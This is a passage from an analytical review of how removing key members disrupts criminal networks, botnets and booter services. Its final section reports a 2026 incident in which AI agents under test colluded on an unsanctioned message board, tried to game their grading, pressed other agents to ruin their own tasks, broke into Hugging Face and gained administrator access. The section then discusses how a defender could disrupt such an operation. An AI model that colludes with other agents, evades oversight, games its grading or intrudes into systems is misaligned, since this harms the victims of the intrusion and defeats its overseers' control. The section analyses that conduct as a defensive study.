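In the Swedish networks, 67% of key players were not the most active offenders in their networks, and 50% did not have the highest betweenness. The model predicted that removing the key player would cut crime by 38% in a network of average size. To test this prediction, Lindquist and Zenou looked at who had disappeared from the records of joint offending in 2003–2005, and compared the fall in crime in networks missing their key player with the fall in networks missing someone else.

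| Alternative target | Predicted advantage of removing the key player | Observed advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Random member | 14% | 6.4% |
| Most active offender | 13% | 2.4% |
| Highest betweenness | 7% | 7.3% |
| Highest eigenvector centrality | 4% | 17.8% |

(The paper's introduction gives 6.3% for betweenness.) Eigenvector centrality scores people higher if their contacts are well connected. The key player was the better target in every comparison, which supports the theory, but only the figure for betweenness is close to the prediction. The person with the highest eigenvector centrality should have been the next best target but was the worst, apparently worse than a random member. The rows are not strictly comparable, because each covers only the networks where the two targets were different people, but the match is still poor.

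A bigger problem is that Lindquist and Zenou counted people as removed if police did not suspect them of a joint offence in the second period. Some were dead or in prison, but others may have given up crime, started working alone or avoided detection. If a group of friends gradually leaves crime because its members grow older and find jobs, its key player will often be counted as removed and its crime will fall, without either causing the other. When Lindquist and Zenou looked only at people who had died, emigrated or received long prison sentences, the estimates were mostly similar but much less precise.

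### What happens when an offender dies

Lindquist and Zenou replaced their 2014 paper with *Spillovers in Criminal Networks* (Lindquist, Patacchini and colleagues, 2024), which studies only the effects of deaths, whose timing should have little to do with how a group was already faring. The researchers followed 108,018 Swedes whom police suspected of joint offences between 2010 and 2012, of whom 679 died. They excluded 30 who died from assaults, since a killing might be part of a conflict that also changed how the survivors behaved.

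In the year after a death, suspected offences fell by 47% among the dead person's direct co-offenders, 15% among people two steps away and 8% among people three steps away. The effect at three steps almost disappeared among people who experienced only one such death. Direct co-offenders committed fewer crimes both alone and with others, and they did not fully replace the person they had lost.

These figures probably overstate the effect on direct co-offenders. A person counts as a co-offender of someone who died only if the two were suspected of committing an offence together between 2010 and 2012, before the death. Every survivor in this group therefore has at least one joint offence before the death but may have none afterwards. For a death in month 25 of the 36, the median in the study's group-level data, that one offence adds about 0.04 a month to the average before the death, compared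 with an estimated fall of 0.14 joint offences a month. The researchers checked their method by assigning the deaths to random people, but this check would not reveal the bias because it breaks the link between the offence and the death.

The estimated fall in the number of people each survivor offended with, 0.217 a month, is larger than the average before the death, 0.187, which also suggests that something is wrong. The estimate could be right only if the number would otherwise have risen. The results at two steps are smaller but more trustworthy, because the offence that links those people to the group could have happened before or after the death.

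Lindquist and colleagues then added up the crime in 643 groups, each made up of a person who died and everyone within three steps. They compared the deaths of people who were above the median in their own network on a given measure with all other deaths:

| Measure | Fall in monthly offences, above the median | Fall in monthly offences, others |
|---|---|---|
| Degree centrality | 3.9 | 1.2 |
| Eigenvector centrality | 2.5 | 1.3 |
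| Number of offences | 2.5 | 1.0 |

The totals include the dead person's own offences. Losing a hub reduced crime more than losing a prolific offender, mainly because of the effect on other people's offending. This fits the network of seven at the lower level of influence, where the well-connected members are the key players. If encouragement fades quickly with distance, counting a person's direct ties may work nearly as well as the full formula, and it does not require an estimate of a.

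But the comparison is between groups of different sizes. In a network of two people, both have one tie, so neither can be above the median. The hubs who died must therefore have come from larger networks, which have more members left whose offending can fall. The result could still help an agency choose among thousands of small groups, but it is weaker evidence that arresting the hub of a particular gang would achieve more than arresting another member. The researchers did not test betweenness or intercentrality, so the study provides no evidence about brokers.

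Death also differs from arrest because it is permanent, doesn't warn the survivors that police are watching, and cannot produce an informant. Half of the Swedish networks had only two members, so the failure to replace dead members is weak evidence about a trafficking group that can recruit.

### When a partner goes to prison

Philippe (2017), in *Incarcerate one to calm the others?*, studied the effect of imprisonment itself in France. He used national conviction records from 2003 to 2012 to identify almost 25,000 pairs of offenders and more than 9,000 groups of three to seven who had been convicted together. He followed each person for four years and compared the months when a partner was in prison with the months when both were free, leaving out the period when anyone was serving a sentence from the original joint trial. Comparing people with themselves removes the bias that would arise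 if the most active offenders also had the most active partners.

In pairs of offenders, one partner's imprisonment reduced the other's chance of a new conviction until the imprisoned partner was released. The reduction was 5% according to the abstract of Philippe's paper, or about 8% according to its introduction. Philippe found no effect in groups of three to seven, perhaps because a member who loses one partner still has others.

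In pairs of offenders tried together, Philippe took the likely leader to be the one who received the harsher sentence, had more convictions at that trial or had more criminal experience. Imprisoning the leader reduced the follower's offending, but imprisoning the follower did not affect the leader's. This supports targeting influential offenders, though a harsher sentence is only a rough sign of who leads.

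The effect appeared among people convicted of violence, vandalism or drug use, but not among those convicted of robbery or drug dealing, which is more discouraging for anyone hoping to break up a drug ring. Philippe concludes that people behave less recklessly when a companion is away, for instance by drinking less. If the effect came from losing a partner's skills or contacts, it should have been clearest among dealers and robbers.

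The French effect is far smaller than the Norwegian one, and it ended on release, while the Norwegian effect continued for years. Norwegian prisons may do more to change their inmates. Philippe also used a different method, comparing periods in the same person's life without random assignment. But he found a similar effect when the partner was imprisoned for a traffic offence or an old crime, which makes it less likely that an event affecting both partners explains the result.

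### Killing or capturing militant leaders

Studies of militant groups usually examine the removal of people in formal positions, such as commanders or founders. Removing a leader is related to removing a hub or broker but is not the same, because a leader may be neither, as the 'Ndrangheta cases showed. A group might collapse without its leader because nobody else can settle disputes or command loyalty, even if every tie among the other members remains.

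After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American counter-terrorism concentrated on manhunts for al-Qaeda's leaders, which senior officials regarded as a "silver bullet", according to Texas National Security Review's *No Silver Bullets*. The political scientist Jenna Jordan tested this approach in *When Heads Roll* (2009) by examining 298 incidents since 1945 in which a state had targeted a group's leaders (University of Chicago Magazine, *Rethinking the rolling heads*). She found that older and larger groups were particularly resilient, and that groups whose leaders were targeted failed less often than others. Of the groups that kept their leaders, she found that 70% collapsed (Wilson Quarterly, 2010).

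That comparison could mislead even if removing a leader had no effect. Suppose that 50 of 100 new groups collapse in their first year, before any government has had time to find their leaders. Of the 50 survivors, 25 later lose a leader and 25 do not, and ten in each set collapse. In total, 60 of the 75 groups that never lost a leader have collapsed, or 80%, compared with ten of the 25 that did, or 40%. Losing a leader seems to protect a group only because a group has to survive for a while before it can lose one.

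Price (2012), in *Targeting Top Terrorists*, compared the mortality rates of terrorist groups, which account for how long groups have lasted. He included only groups with at least four attacks, one of them fatal, which excluded many that barely existed. Groups that had lost a leader were significantly more likely to end, whatever their size or ideology. *Leadership Decapitation and the End of Terrorist Groups*, a summary of his research published by the journal International Security, adds that removing leaders works better early in a group's life. This partly agrees with Jordan, who also found older groups hard to destroy, but Price and Jordan disagree more clearly about large groups and about whether removing leaders generally helps.

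Price argues that terrorist groups depend on their leaders because the groups are violent, secretive and held together by values, which makes leaders hard to replace. Drug cartels are also violent and secretive, but they can attract successors with money. His results may therefore apply less well to organised crime, even if they are right about terrorism.

Governments may catch leaders when their groups are already failing, and mortality rates do not rule this out. Patrick Johnston's *Does Decapitation Work?* (2012), a study of campaigns against insurgents, addressed this problem more directly by comparing successful attempts to kill or capture a leader with failed ones. Johnston objected that earlier security research had looked only at cases where leaders were removed, and so had no comparison group. In both successful and failed attempts, the government had decided to strike and had some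 idea where to find its target, and luck often determined the outcome. Campaigns were more likely to end quickly after a successful attempt than after a failed one.

This design is the strongest of the three, though whether an attempt succeeds is not purely a matter of chance. A group that is losing members and territory may also guard its leader badly, so successful attempts could still be more common against weak groups. A failed attempt might also have its own effects, for example by making the leader a hero. Captures can weaken a group through the information they yield, as well as by removing the leader. Johnston notes that the Italian authorities used information from captured leaders of the Red Brigades, a left-wing terrorist group, to dismantle the rest of the group. Jordan found that arresting second-tier leaders worked better than killing them, possibly because those arrested gave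 information.

According to a review of her later book (NDU Press, 2023), Jordan still expects removing leaders to have little effect on groups such as al-Qaeda, the Islamic State and Hamas. Hamas's leadership had survived 81 targeting incidents, which she attributes to its bureaucracy, social services and community support. An organisation with written procedures and several candidates for each post has what Sparrow would call substitutes, even at the top. The average effects that Price and Johnston found could therefore be real and still be a poor guide to the groups that governments most want to destroy.

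### Captures and violence in Mexico

Research on Mexico's cartels has mostly measured violence rather than whether groups survive. Three studies from 2015 examined the period after the federal government sent the army against the cartels in December 2006.

Calderón, Robles and colleagues (2015), in *The Beheading of Criminal Organizations and the Dynamics of Violence in Mexico*, compared municipalities where the authorities had captured or killed a cartel figure with combinations of other municipalities that had similar levels of violence beforehand. After a leader was removed, cartel-related killings rose, mostly within six months, and homicides among the general population rose for longer. Removing a lieutenant seemed to increase violence only in places on the drug transport network. Phillips (2015), in *How Does Leadership Decapitation Affect Violence?*, found that any reduction in violence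 after a removal was short-lived and that increases followed.

Captures may still have occurred in places where violence was about to increase anyway. Dell (2015), in *Trafficking Networks and the Mexican Drug War*, avoided much of this problem by studying close mayoral elections. Mayors from the PAN, the party then in national government, were more likely to support crackdowns. Towns where the PAN narrowly won should otherwise resemble towns where it narrowly lost, so later differences in violence between them probably come from who won. Drug-related violence rose substantially after narrow PAN victories. However, Dell tested crackdowns in general and did not isolate the effect of capturing leaders.

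In her explanation, the crackdown weakened the traffickers who controlled a town, and rivals then fought to take it from them. She also found that traffickers moved drugs to other routes, where violence increased too. The Mexican results do not contradict Price, because a removal can shorten a group's life and still make the area more dangerous, especially if several armed groups want the same territory.

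The capture of Ismael Zambada, a founder of the Sinaloa cartel, had similar consequences. American agents arrested him on 25 July 2024, when he landed near El Paso with Joaquín Guzmán López, a son of his former partner "El Chapo" Guzmán. That September, war broke out between Zambada's followers and the faction led by Guzmán's sons. Homicides in Sinaloa rose sharply, and the fighting continued through 2025.

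The way Zambada was removed may have contributed to the war, along with the loss of the man who held the cartel's two factions together. Zambada said that Guzmán López had kidnapped him and handed him over, which gave Zambada's followers a reason for revenge as well as a vacancy to fill. If Zambada had died of natural causes, the factions might have found it easier to agree on what came next.

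## Takedowns of botnets and online criminal services

A botnet is a network of hijacked computers that criminals control remotely. Unlike the Sinaloa cartel, which had no ready replacement for Zambada, a botnet can replace almost any of its nodes by infecting another computer. It may include more than a million computers, whose owners usually don't know about the infection, so police gain little by removing these computers one at a time.

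The best target for a takedown depends on how instructions reach the infected computers. In many botnets a central server sends them, so the network is a star. If police seize that server, the computers stay infected but receive no more instructions. Some operators put a few more servers between the central server and the infected computers. Team Cymru's *Inside DanaBot's Infrastructure* describes a botnet whose customers each had an intermediate server or shared one, with at least five or six of these servers active at any time. Even there, defenders had to take down only a small number of machines.

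In a peer-to-peer botnet, the infected computers pass instructions to one another. If each has ties to about 20 others, chosen at random, and police disconnect 90% of the computers, the rest keep two ties each on average. That is enough to keep about 80% of the remaining computers in one connected group. Instructions can still spread through that group, so police have to cut off nearly the whole network at about the same time, which usually requires internet providers and agencies in several countries to cooperate. In 2014 the US Justice Department and its foreign partners carried out an operation of this sort against GameOver Zeus, a peer-to-peer botnet used to steal from bank accounts.

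A central server is a hub by any centrality measure, but it does not meet Sparrow's other criterion for a good target, that it be hard to replace, because its owner can rent another one. The software, the people who maintain it and the customers' trust are harder to replace, but they do not appear on a map of connections between computers.

### Emotet's ten-month absence

Emotet's operators rented out access to infected computers, and their customers used it to install password stealers or ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. On 27 January 2021, authorities in eight countries took control of Emotet's servers, according to *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) by Eurojust, the EU agency that coordinates prosecutors. In April, police used that control to send the infected computers a final update that removed Emotet, as Bitsight's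 *Emotet Botnet Rises Again* describes, so the operation removed the network's ordinary nodes as well as its hub.

Emotet returned in November 2021, when the network of another botnet, Trickbot, helped to rebuild it. The two were business partners, and Emotet's operators had earlier spread Trickbot's malware. Trend Micro's *Bruised but Not Broken* cites researchers who attributed the return largely to Conti, a ransomware group that had relied on Emotet to get into its victims' systems. A map of Emotet alone would have left out both the partner that could restart it and the customer that wanted it back, much as a map of the drug group alone in the Naples simulation left out the traffickers' valuable ties to outside suppliers.

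Emotet was slow to rebuild. Its new servers ran steadily from November 2021, but Black Lotus Labs' *Emotet Redux* found few infected computers until mid-January 2022. The Hacker News reported that Emotet had infected about 130,000 computers between its return and that spring, compared with at least 1.6 million before the takedown. The first figure is about 8% of the second, though the two cover different lengths of time.

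Emotet therefore lost ten months of business and was much smaller for some time afterwards. This is a substantial effect on one service, but its customers may have found other ways into their victims' systems. Botnets can also go quiet without police action. ITPro's *Hundreds of thousands of Emotet attacks spotted daily after four-month hiatus* treats Emotet's inactivity from July to November 2022 as a break by its operators.

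Some of the people behind Emotet kept working after it was taken down. When police arrested four suspects in May 2024, Eurojust's *Major operation to take down dangerous malware systems* (2024) reported that some of them had helped to run Emotet, and that Emotet's operators had created the botnets police were now dismantling. Not all of these botnets can have been created after Emotet's takedown, since they include Trickbot, which was already running by then.

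### LockBit and its affiliates

LockBit's operators rented ransomware to affiliates, who carried out the attacks and shared the ransoms. In Operation Cronos in February 2024, Britain's National Crime Agency and its partners took over the group's servers and the website where it published stolen data. They used the site to publish information about LockBit instead of switching it off, and they showed affiliates who logged in a message saying that police had their details.

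LockBit opened a new site within days. In May the National Crime Agency named the man it believed led the group and reported that monthly LockBit attacks in the UK had fallen by 73% since February, while the number of affiliates had dropped from 194 to 69. These figures come from the agency that ran the operation and cover less than three months. Affiliates who leave LockBit can rent ransomware from someone else, so the figures may reflect LockBit's loss of customers more than an overall fall in ransomware attacks. Officials told CyberScoop in 2025 that ransomware gangs routinely re-form under new names after arrests and takedowns.

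### Successive rounds of Operation Endgame

Police designed Operation Endgame to affect many gangs at once by targeting the malware that criminals use to break into systems, since one supplier of such malware may serve many ransomware groups. Eurojust presented the first round, in May 2024, as a follow-up to the Emotet takedown. A year later, police targeted successors to the malware from that round, according to Eurojust's *Coordinated action to take down the most dangerous malware variants* (2025). Later rounds appear in Infosecurity Magazine's *Operation Endgame 3.0 Dismantles Three Major Malware Networks*, Eurojust's *Operation Endgame continues* (2026) and Otto's *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials* (2026).

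| Round | Main targets | Servers | Domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | IcedID, Pikabot, Smokeloader, Bumblebee, Trickbot | over 100 | over 2,000 |
| May 2025 | Bumblebee, Trickbot, Qakbot, DanaBot and three others | over 300 | 650 |
| November 2025 | Rhadamanthys, VenomRAT, Elysium | over 1,025 | 20 |
| June 2026 | SocGholish, StealC, Amadey | 326 | 142 |
| November 2026 | CastleRAT, Gootloader, StealC | 235 | 257 |

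The numbers of domains and servers taken down are a poor guide to the damage done. The May 2024 round took down a hundred times as many domains as the November 2025 round but only a tenth as many servers, and neither count measures how many fewer computers criminals infected afterwards.

Bumblebee and Trickbot were takedown targets in both 2024 and 2025. Microsoft had nearly eliminated Trickbot in 2020, but its operators quickly restored it, according to TechTarget. DanaBot was active again on rebuilt servers by November 2025, six months after police dismantled it (ThaiCERT's *DanaBot Resurfaces After Six-Month Hiatus Despite Major Takedown Operation* (2025)).

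Lumma, a password stealer that police and companies attacked separately in May 2025, recovered even faster. It had infected nearly 400,000 computers in the previous two months, according to SecurityWeek, and its developer confirmed losing thousands of domains. But the authorities failed to seize the central server, and SC Media reported that Lumma was back to near-normal levels two months later. Emotet, which lost its servers and its infected computers, took five times as long just to reappear. Two cases are only suggestive, but they fit what one would expect of a star network, where losing the hub matters more than losing the domains that lead to it.

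The repeated removal of StealC servers tests da Cunha and Gonçalves's proposal to strike a network again before it recovers. Dutch police have watched for new StealC servers since the June 2026 round, according to Politie's *Internationale actie maakt netwerken van cybercriminelen onschadelijk* (2026). By 12 November the authorities had removed 102 StealC servers, or about five a week if all of them date from after June. The announcement doesn't report whether infections fell, so it is unclear whether the removals are working.

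The November round may help victims even if all three services come back, because stolen passwords stop working once their owners change them. Police recovered stolen login details belonging to 6.4 million people and are passing them to services that let people check whether their own are included.

### How long attack-for-hire services stay down

Booters are websites that let customers, for a few dollars a month, flood someone else's website or home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Many of the customers are teenagers and video gamers. Researchers can count these attacks week by week, so they can measure how police action affects the number of attacks across the whole trade, not only those from the targeted service.

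In *Booting the Booters*, Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019) used decoy computers, which attackers mistook for machines they could exploit, to count attacks. They modelled how many attacks to expect each week between June 2016 and April 2019, given the season and a rising trend, and looked for periods when the number fell well below that. For the FBI's seizures of December 2018, the model's coefficient was −0.393, so attacks were e^−0.393 ≈ 0.68 times the expected number, a fall of 32%.

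| Event | Fall in attacks | Duration in weeks | Weeks' worth of attacks prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackForums closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 | 3.9 |
| Sentencing in the vDOS case, December 2017 | 24% | 3 | 0.7 |
| Police seize Webstresser, April 2018 | 21% | 3 | 0.6 |
| Sentencing in the Mirai case and other actions, October 2018 | 40% | 8 | 3.2 |
| FBI seizes 15 domains and announces three arrests, December 2018 | 32% | 10 | 3.2 |

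The last column shows the fall multiplied by its duration. By this measure, the seizure of Webstresser had the smallest effect, even though it is the clearest example here of removing a hub, since Webstresser was the biggest booter at the time.

Collier and colleagues first found drops in attacks and then matched them to police actions and court cases. There were about a dozen of these events in under three years, so some matches could be coincidence, but differences between countries make that less likely. After the Webstresser seizure, attacks fell significantly in the United States and much of Europe but not in Russia. In the Netherlands, whose police had led the operation, attacks more than doubled, apparently in revenge.

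*DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) also found only a temporary reduction after December 2018, using traffic data from an internet exchange and two internet providers.

A larger campaign four years later did no better. On 14 December 2022 the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to 48 booters, about half of those in operation. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect using four datasets. The first three rows below cover the type of attack most associated with booters.

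| Source of data | Weekly attacks before and after | Modelled change, December 2022 | Modelled change, Christmas 2021, without seizures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch decoys | 45,000 to 25,000 | −39% | −37% |
| AmpPot decoys | 80,000 to 40,000 | −43% | +24% (not significant) |
| Netscout, a network monitoring company | 100,000 to 70,000 | −16% | −18% |
| Booters' own counters | 55 million to 45 million | −13% | −9% (not significant) |

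Vu and colleagues summarise the fall as 20–40% and say it lasted at most about six weeks. The coefficients in their models give the slightly wider range in the third column. In two of the four datasets, attacks fell by almost as much, or slightly more, the previous Christmas, when police had seized nothing. The researchers accept that their estimates are an upper bound on the effect of the seizures. They still credit the seizures with some of the fall, because 2022 was the only year in which the fall was significant in all four datasets.

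The operation also missed the main hubs. Vu and colleagues describe the 48 booters as the largest on the market, but report that two services responsible for over half of all self-reported attacks survived. The campaign is therefore better evidence about removing many mid-sized suppliers than about removing the top ones. New small booters accounted for the recovery. In 2018, by contrast, the FBI closed two of the three biggest services, and the third ended up with about 60% of the market.

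On 5 May 2023 police seized 13 more domains, with no clear effect on attacks. This operation was about a quarter the size of the first, and nine of the 11 booters it hit had already come back once, so it mostly affected operators who had proved persistent.

### People, servers, suppliers and reputation

Police can seize servers and domains quickly, but operators can also replace them quickly. Of the 48 booters seized in December 2022, 25 returned, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 seized in May returned, with a median time of 42 hours. But 23 of the December booters never came back, so a seizure can permanently remove operators who were not very committed. The seizures affected the market as a whole only briefly.

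Arresting a botnet's operators should do more than taking down the botnet, since they can build another, but they are hard to reach. After the May 2025 round of Endgame, the authorities had international warrants for 20 suspects, and German police put 18 on the EU's Most Wanted list of fugitives. Team Cymru suspects that DanaBot's operators work from Russia. Collier and colleagues found that publicity about prosecutions and sentences had no consistent effect on booters, and they left open whether arrests add much to a takedown. This evidence doesn't show what would happen if police caught everyone who ran a major botnet. The arrest of VenomRAT's suspected main operator in Greece in November 2025 may eventually provide some evidence.

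A single arrest or seizure might hurt many gangs if it removes a supplier they share. A seller of network access, for example, is a broker between people who break into companies and people who extort them. When police seized Webstresser, several smaller booters that had been reselling its attacks also disappeared. But those booters had contributed only a small share of all attacks, and the market recovered within weeks.

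Criminals may be easier to cut off from legitimate suppliers than from criminal ones, because legitimate suppliers obey the law. When PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, only 11% of the customers who had paid vDOS, a large booter, through PayPal switched to Bitcoin, according to research that Collier and colleagues cite. Even so, vDOS probably stayed profitable until its operators were arrested in 2016.

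The large hacking forum HackForums was also a broker, because customers went there to find and compare booters. The owner closed the booter section after a phone call with an FBI agent, apparently without an arrest or a seizure. Of the events that Collier and colleagues found, this closure prevented the most weeks' worth of attacks. The December 2018 seizures prevented more attacks in total, because the expected weekly number had roughly tripled by then. A successor forum drew almost 800 members before it closed in April 2018. Vu and colleagues report that customers and sellers have since dispersed to separate chat channels with no central meeting place. This change in the market's structure was permanent, but the number of attacks rose again.

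Police attack a service's reputation to make customers afraid of it or of each other. Around the December 2022 seizures, the National Crime Agency ran fake booters that warned anyone who registered. The sites drew about 7,000 visits in two months, with most of the interest fading within about a week. Some forum users then warned others that any booter might be a police trap. This tactic resembles the one in the darknet market simulation, where lower ratings put buyers off without removing any vendor, but here the police were attacking trust in the whole market.

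Vu and colleagues found that booter users were more afraid of arrest than they had been five years earlier, and that far fewer believed booters were legal. Such a slow change cannot be attributed to any single action. The effect of an earlier advertising campaign is easier to assess. From December 2017 to June 2018, the National Crime Agency paid for search adverts telling young people in Britain that denial-of-service attacks are illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped increasing, while those on American targets kept rising. The adverts cost only a few thousand pounds, but attacks on British targets began increasing again within months of the campaign's end.

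The best evidence of lasting damage concerns individual services and their names. Booters that returned after the December 2022 takedowns attracted 80–90% fewer visits than before, even though most used web addresses similar to their old ones. Customers may have distrusted the returning sites, or some may not have found the new addresses. LockBit also lost affiliates, who had been told directly that police knew who they were. For the trade as a whole, the longest measured reduction lasted a few months, after HackForums closed its booter section.

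Police seized 27 more booters in December 2024 and carried out another round of takedowns in April 2026 (The Hacker News, 2026). *Taking Down Booters* (Light Blue Touchpaper, 2025) argues that it would be a win if booters stopped being casual tools for teenagers and became niche services for committed criminals. By that standard, the campaign could succeed without greatly reducing the number of attacks, as long as fewer teenagers launched them.

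## Which positions to target in an operation run by rogue AI agents

An AI agent is a running copy of an AI model that uses tools, such as a command line, to work on a task for hours or days. Agents can write their own instructions, unlike the infected computers in a botnet, which carry out instructions that people write. In a rogue operation, many agents on several machines or accounts pursue a goal that the people running them did not approve.

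An operation of this kind took place in July 2026. While OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability, agents that it had meant to keep apart joined forces and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from AI, examined the agents' messages and transcripts. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Many of their figures are approximate because they relied on AI models to sort most of the material.

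### Coordinators and recruiters

Each agent had a task from ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to break into a program through one specified flaw. Some of the tasks were impossible, and the agents assigned to them looked for ways to cheat, noticed traces of other agents on a shared internal service, and began leaving messages there.

One agent started the main board late on 8 July with a request for help. Within six hours, 76 agents had posted nearly 2,000 messages. About four hours later, another agent arrived with the same task as the founder and a much larger computing budget. The founder sent it a file of notes so that it could take over the research.

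This successor was the closest to a hub among the agents. It sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had received work that originated with it. It also appointed recruiters, which looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to run experiments that could ruin their own tasks. The recruiters resembled brokers, but the agents they approached could read the board themselves, so removing a recruiter would not have cut anyone off.

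One project suggests that the successor made a difference. On 9 July several agents set up scripts to report how OpenAI's software graded them after they had finished. The effort seems to have faded that morning and revived only when the successor put other agents in charge and told them to recruit volunteers. The agent that the successor put in charge of another project, on predicting when the agents' machines would restart, made little progress.

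The attack on Hugging Face had different leaders. An agent called 38148c found exposed login credentials on 10 July and a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers the next morning. Other agents repeated its method, and over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board soon joined in. JAN183411 and LILY were among the agents that divided up the work. The successor sent some assignments but was not a main coordinator, and its share of all assignments fell from perhaps 20% on 9 July to about 5% on 11 July. A list of agents to target drawn up on the first day would therefore have been out of date by the third day.

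Most agents did not need a coordinator to recruit them. An AI model classified the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that only 25 joined partly because of an assignment or a division of labour, while 97 joined partly because they were interested in how the test was graded.

### Was the message board the hub?

Which position to target depends on what counts as a node and a tie. If only agents are nodes, and a tie means that two agents can read each other's messages, the board ties each of the 1,200 agents to all the others. Removing any one of them leaves the other 1,199 fully connected. If the board is also a node, the network is a star, and deleting the board leaves every agent isolated. If ties represent assignments, the successor is a hub.

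The star is the most useful of these maps for communication. OpenAI estimates that the main board carried at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages sent through the service that hosted it. But the agents had spare channels. Some had opened a different board five hours before the main one opened, and others exchanged files on outside websites.

The board was central but easy to replace, like a botnet's server. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents in earlier tests had also left each other messages on the internal service. On 6 July the company rebuilt that service after an outage, and the rebuild erased the messages. It resumed the tests on 7 July, and by the following afternoon agents were exchanging messages again.

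The rebuilding does not isolate the effect of removing a channel, because OpenAI had also paused some tests and the agents that built the new board came from new runs. Their ability to build it appears to have come from training. OpenAI found that the research model behind most of the attack had learned to use improvised channels during training, so erasing the messages did not remove that behavior.

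The group also lost its coordinators by accident. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped at once, and by early that morning all eleven that an AI model had ranked as the attack's most important coordinators were gone. The cause is unknown, although Wijk and colleagues suspect an outside process. Activity on the board fell sharply, but this may be partly because many ordinary agents had stopped too and the attack had produced little that helped with the grading. Still, on 13 July another agent was coordinating the work, and agents gained administrator access to the internal service.

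### Experiments with teams of agents

In experiments, researchers can decide who communicates with whom. Most of these experiments test how to protect legitimate teams from faulty or hostile members. A defender against a rogue operation has to apply the results in reverse, since whatever protects a team makes it harder to disrupt.

*ResMAS* (2026) made agents fail at random and found that teams withstood the failures better when they had more agents and more links. The agents' written instructions also affected how well teams withstood failures. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) tested faulty agents in six network structures and found that teams using language models were more reliable than teams of traditional software agents. Both results suggest that removing a few agents from a large, well-connected operation would do little to disrupt it.

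Losing particular messages can do far more damage. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) blocked or corrupted messages in flat, sequential and hierarchical teams, using 100 tasks. At one stage of the work, flat teams' success rate was about 66 percentage points higher than the others' when messages failed to arrive, and about 42 points higher when messages were corrupted. At two other stages, the structures differed by less than 0.7 points. A defender who knows only that an operation is hierarchical therefore cannot tell how much an interruption would hurt it.

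Dense links help a team withstand the loss of members but can expose it to bad information. *Topology Matters* (2025) cites an earlier study, NetSafe, in which densely linked networks were easier to corrupt and agents further from the attacker were safer. Star-like networks deteriorated sharply. *Goal-Aware Identification and Rectification of Misinformation in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) tested three structures, including a chain and a network in which every agent could talk to every other, and found that misinformation did significant damage in all of them.

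*BlindGuard* (2025), which tests software that detects and isolates compromised agents, contains a small example of removing a hub. In one star network, the software isolated the harmless central agent and missed the compromised agent at the edge. The attack still failed to spread, because the outer agents had no other way to reach one another. A defender might likewise stop a rogue operation from spreading by closing an uncompromised service that the agents share, if they have no second channel.

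The same paper calls the star a high-risk structure, but its figures show little difference between a star and a chain. With one of the weaker defences in place, attacks succeeded after three rounds in 28.7%, 28.3% and 8.1% of cases in three sets of results for the star, compared with 27.3%, 23.7% and 8.8% for the chain.

Position also matters when agents try to change what others believe. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026), agents played a naming game, in which players who can see only their neighbours gradually settle on a shared word. The researchers then measured what share of the population it took to overturn that word. The share needed at hubs was never larger than at random positions, and the share needed at random positions was never larger than among agents with few ties. The shares may have been equal in some conditions, so hubs may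 not always have offered an advantage.

*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) provides a model that shows how large the advantage can be. In a star, an outer agent updates its belief b in each round by the rule

b(t + 1) = γs + (1 − γ)[αb(t) + (1 − α)c(t)]

where s is the belief it started with, c is the central agent's belief, γ measures stubbornness, and α is the weight it gives to its own current view. The central agent follows the same rule, with a weighted average of the outer agents' beliefs in place of c.

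Suppose a star network has ten outer agents with equal influence, γ is 0.2, α is 0.5, and every agent starts with a belief of 0 except one, whose belief stays fixed at 1. If that agent is at the centre, the outer agents end up at 0.67. If it is an outer agent, the other nine end up at only 0.07. In a network of 11 where everyone hears everyone, one such agent brings the rest to 0.15. A defender who controlled the messages sent from the centre of a star could therefore influence the group far more than one who impersonated an ordinary member.

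### A role that ten agents can fill

Human networks have weak points partly because few people can do certain jobs, as with the specialists in the Dutch cannabis network. Copies of one AI model, by contrast, have nearly the same skills. Suppose k agents can fill a role and a defender removes each with probability 0.5 before the operation can replace any. If the removals are independent, the probability that none remain to fill the role is 0.5ᵏ.

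The last column of the table adds a shared dependency, such as a single account that all k agents run through. The defender has a 30% chance of shutting it down, which would remove all k agents at once.

| Agents able to fill the role | Role lost | At least one of five such roles lost | Role lost, with a shared dependency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 97% | 65% |
| 2 | 25% | 76% | 48% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 15% | 32% |
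| 10 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 30% |

If ten interchangeable agents fill a role, the defender needs a 93% chance of removing each one to have an even chance of eliminating the role. Trying to cut off something all ten need, with a 30% chance of success, is far more likely to eliminate the role than trying to remove each agent separately, with a 50% chance of success each time.

The July agents are much more likely to have stopped because of a common cause than independently. If each of the eleven coordinators had had a separate 50% chance of stopping that night, all of them would have stopped on only about one such night in 2,000. Among other things, the agents shared OpenAI's machines, and about 95% of those in the attack shared a single research model.

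### Which findings about people carry over?

In July many agents had the necessary skills, but computing budget was scarce. The founder handed its work to an agent with more budget left, and recruiters sought out agents with almost none. Cutting off the agents that can keep running longest might therefore be the nearest equivalent to arresting a scarce specialist. Copies of a model may also share weaknesses. None of the agents had found a general way to fool the grading by 13 July, despite thousands of messages on the subject.

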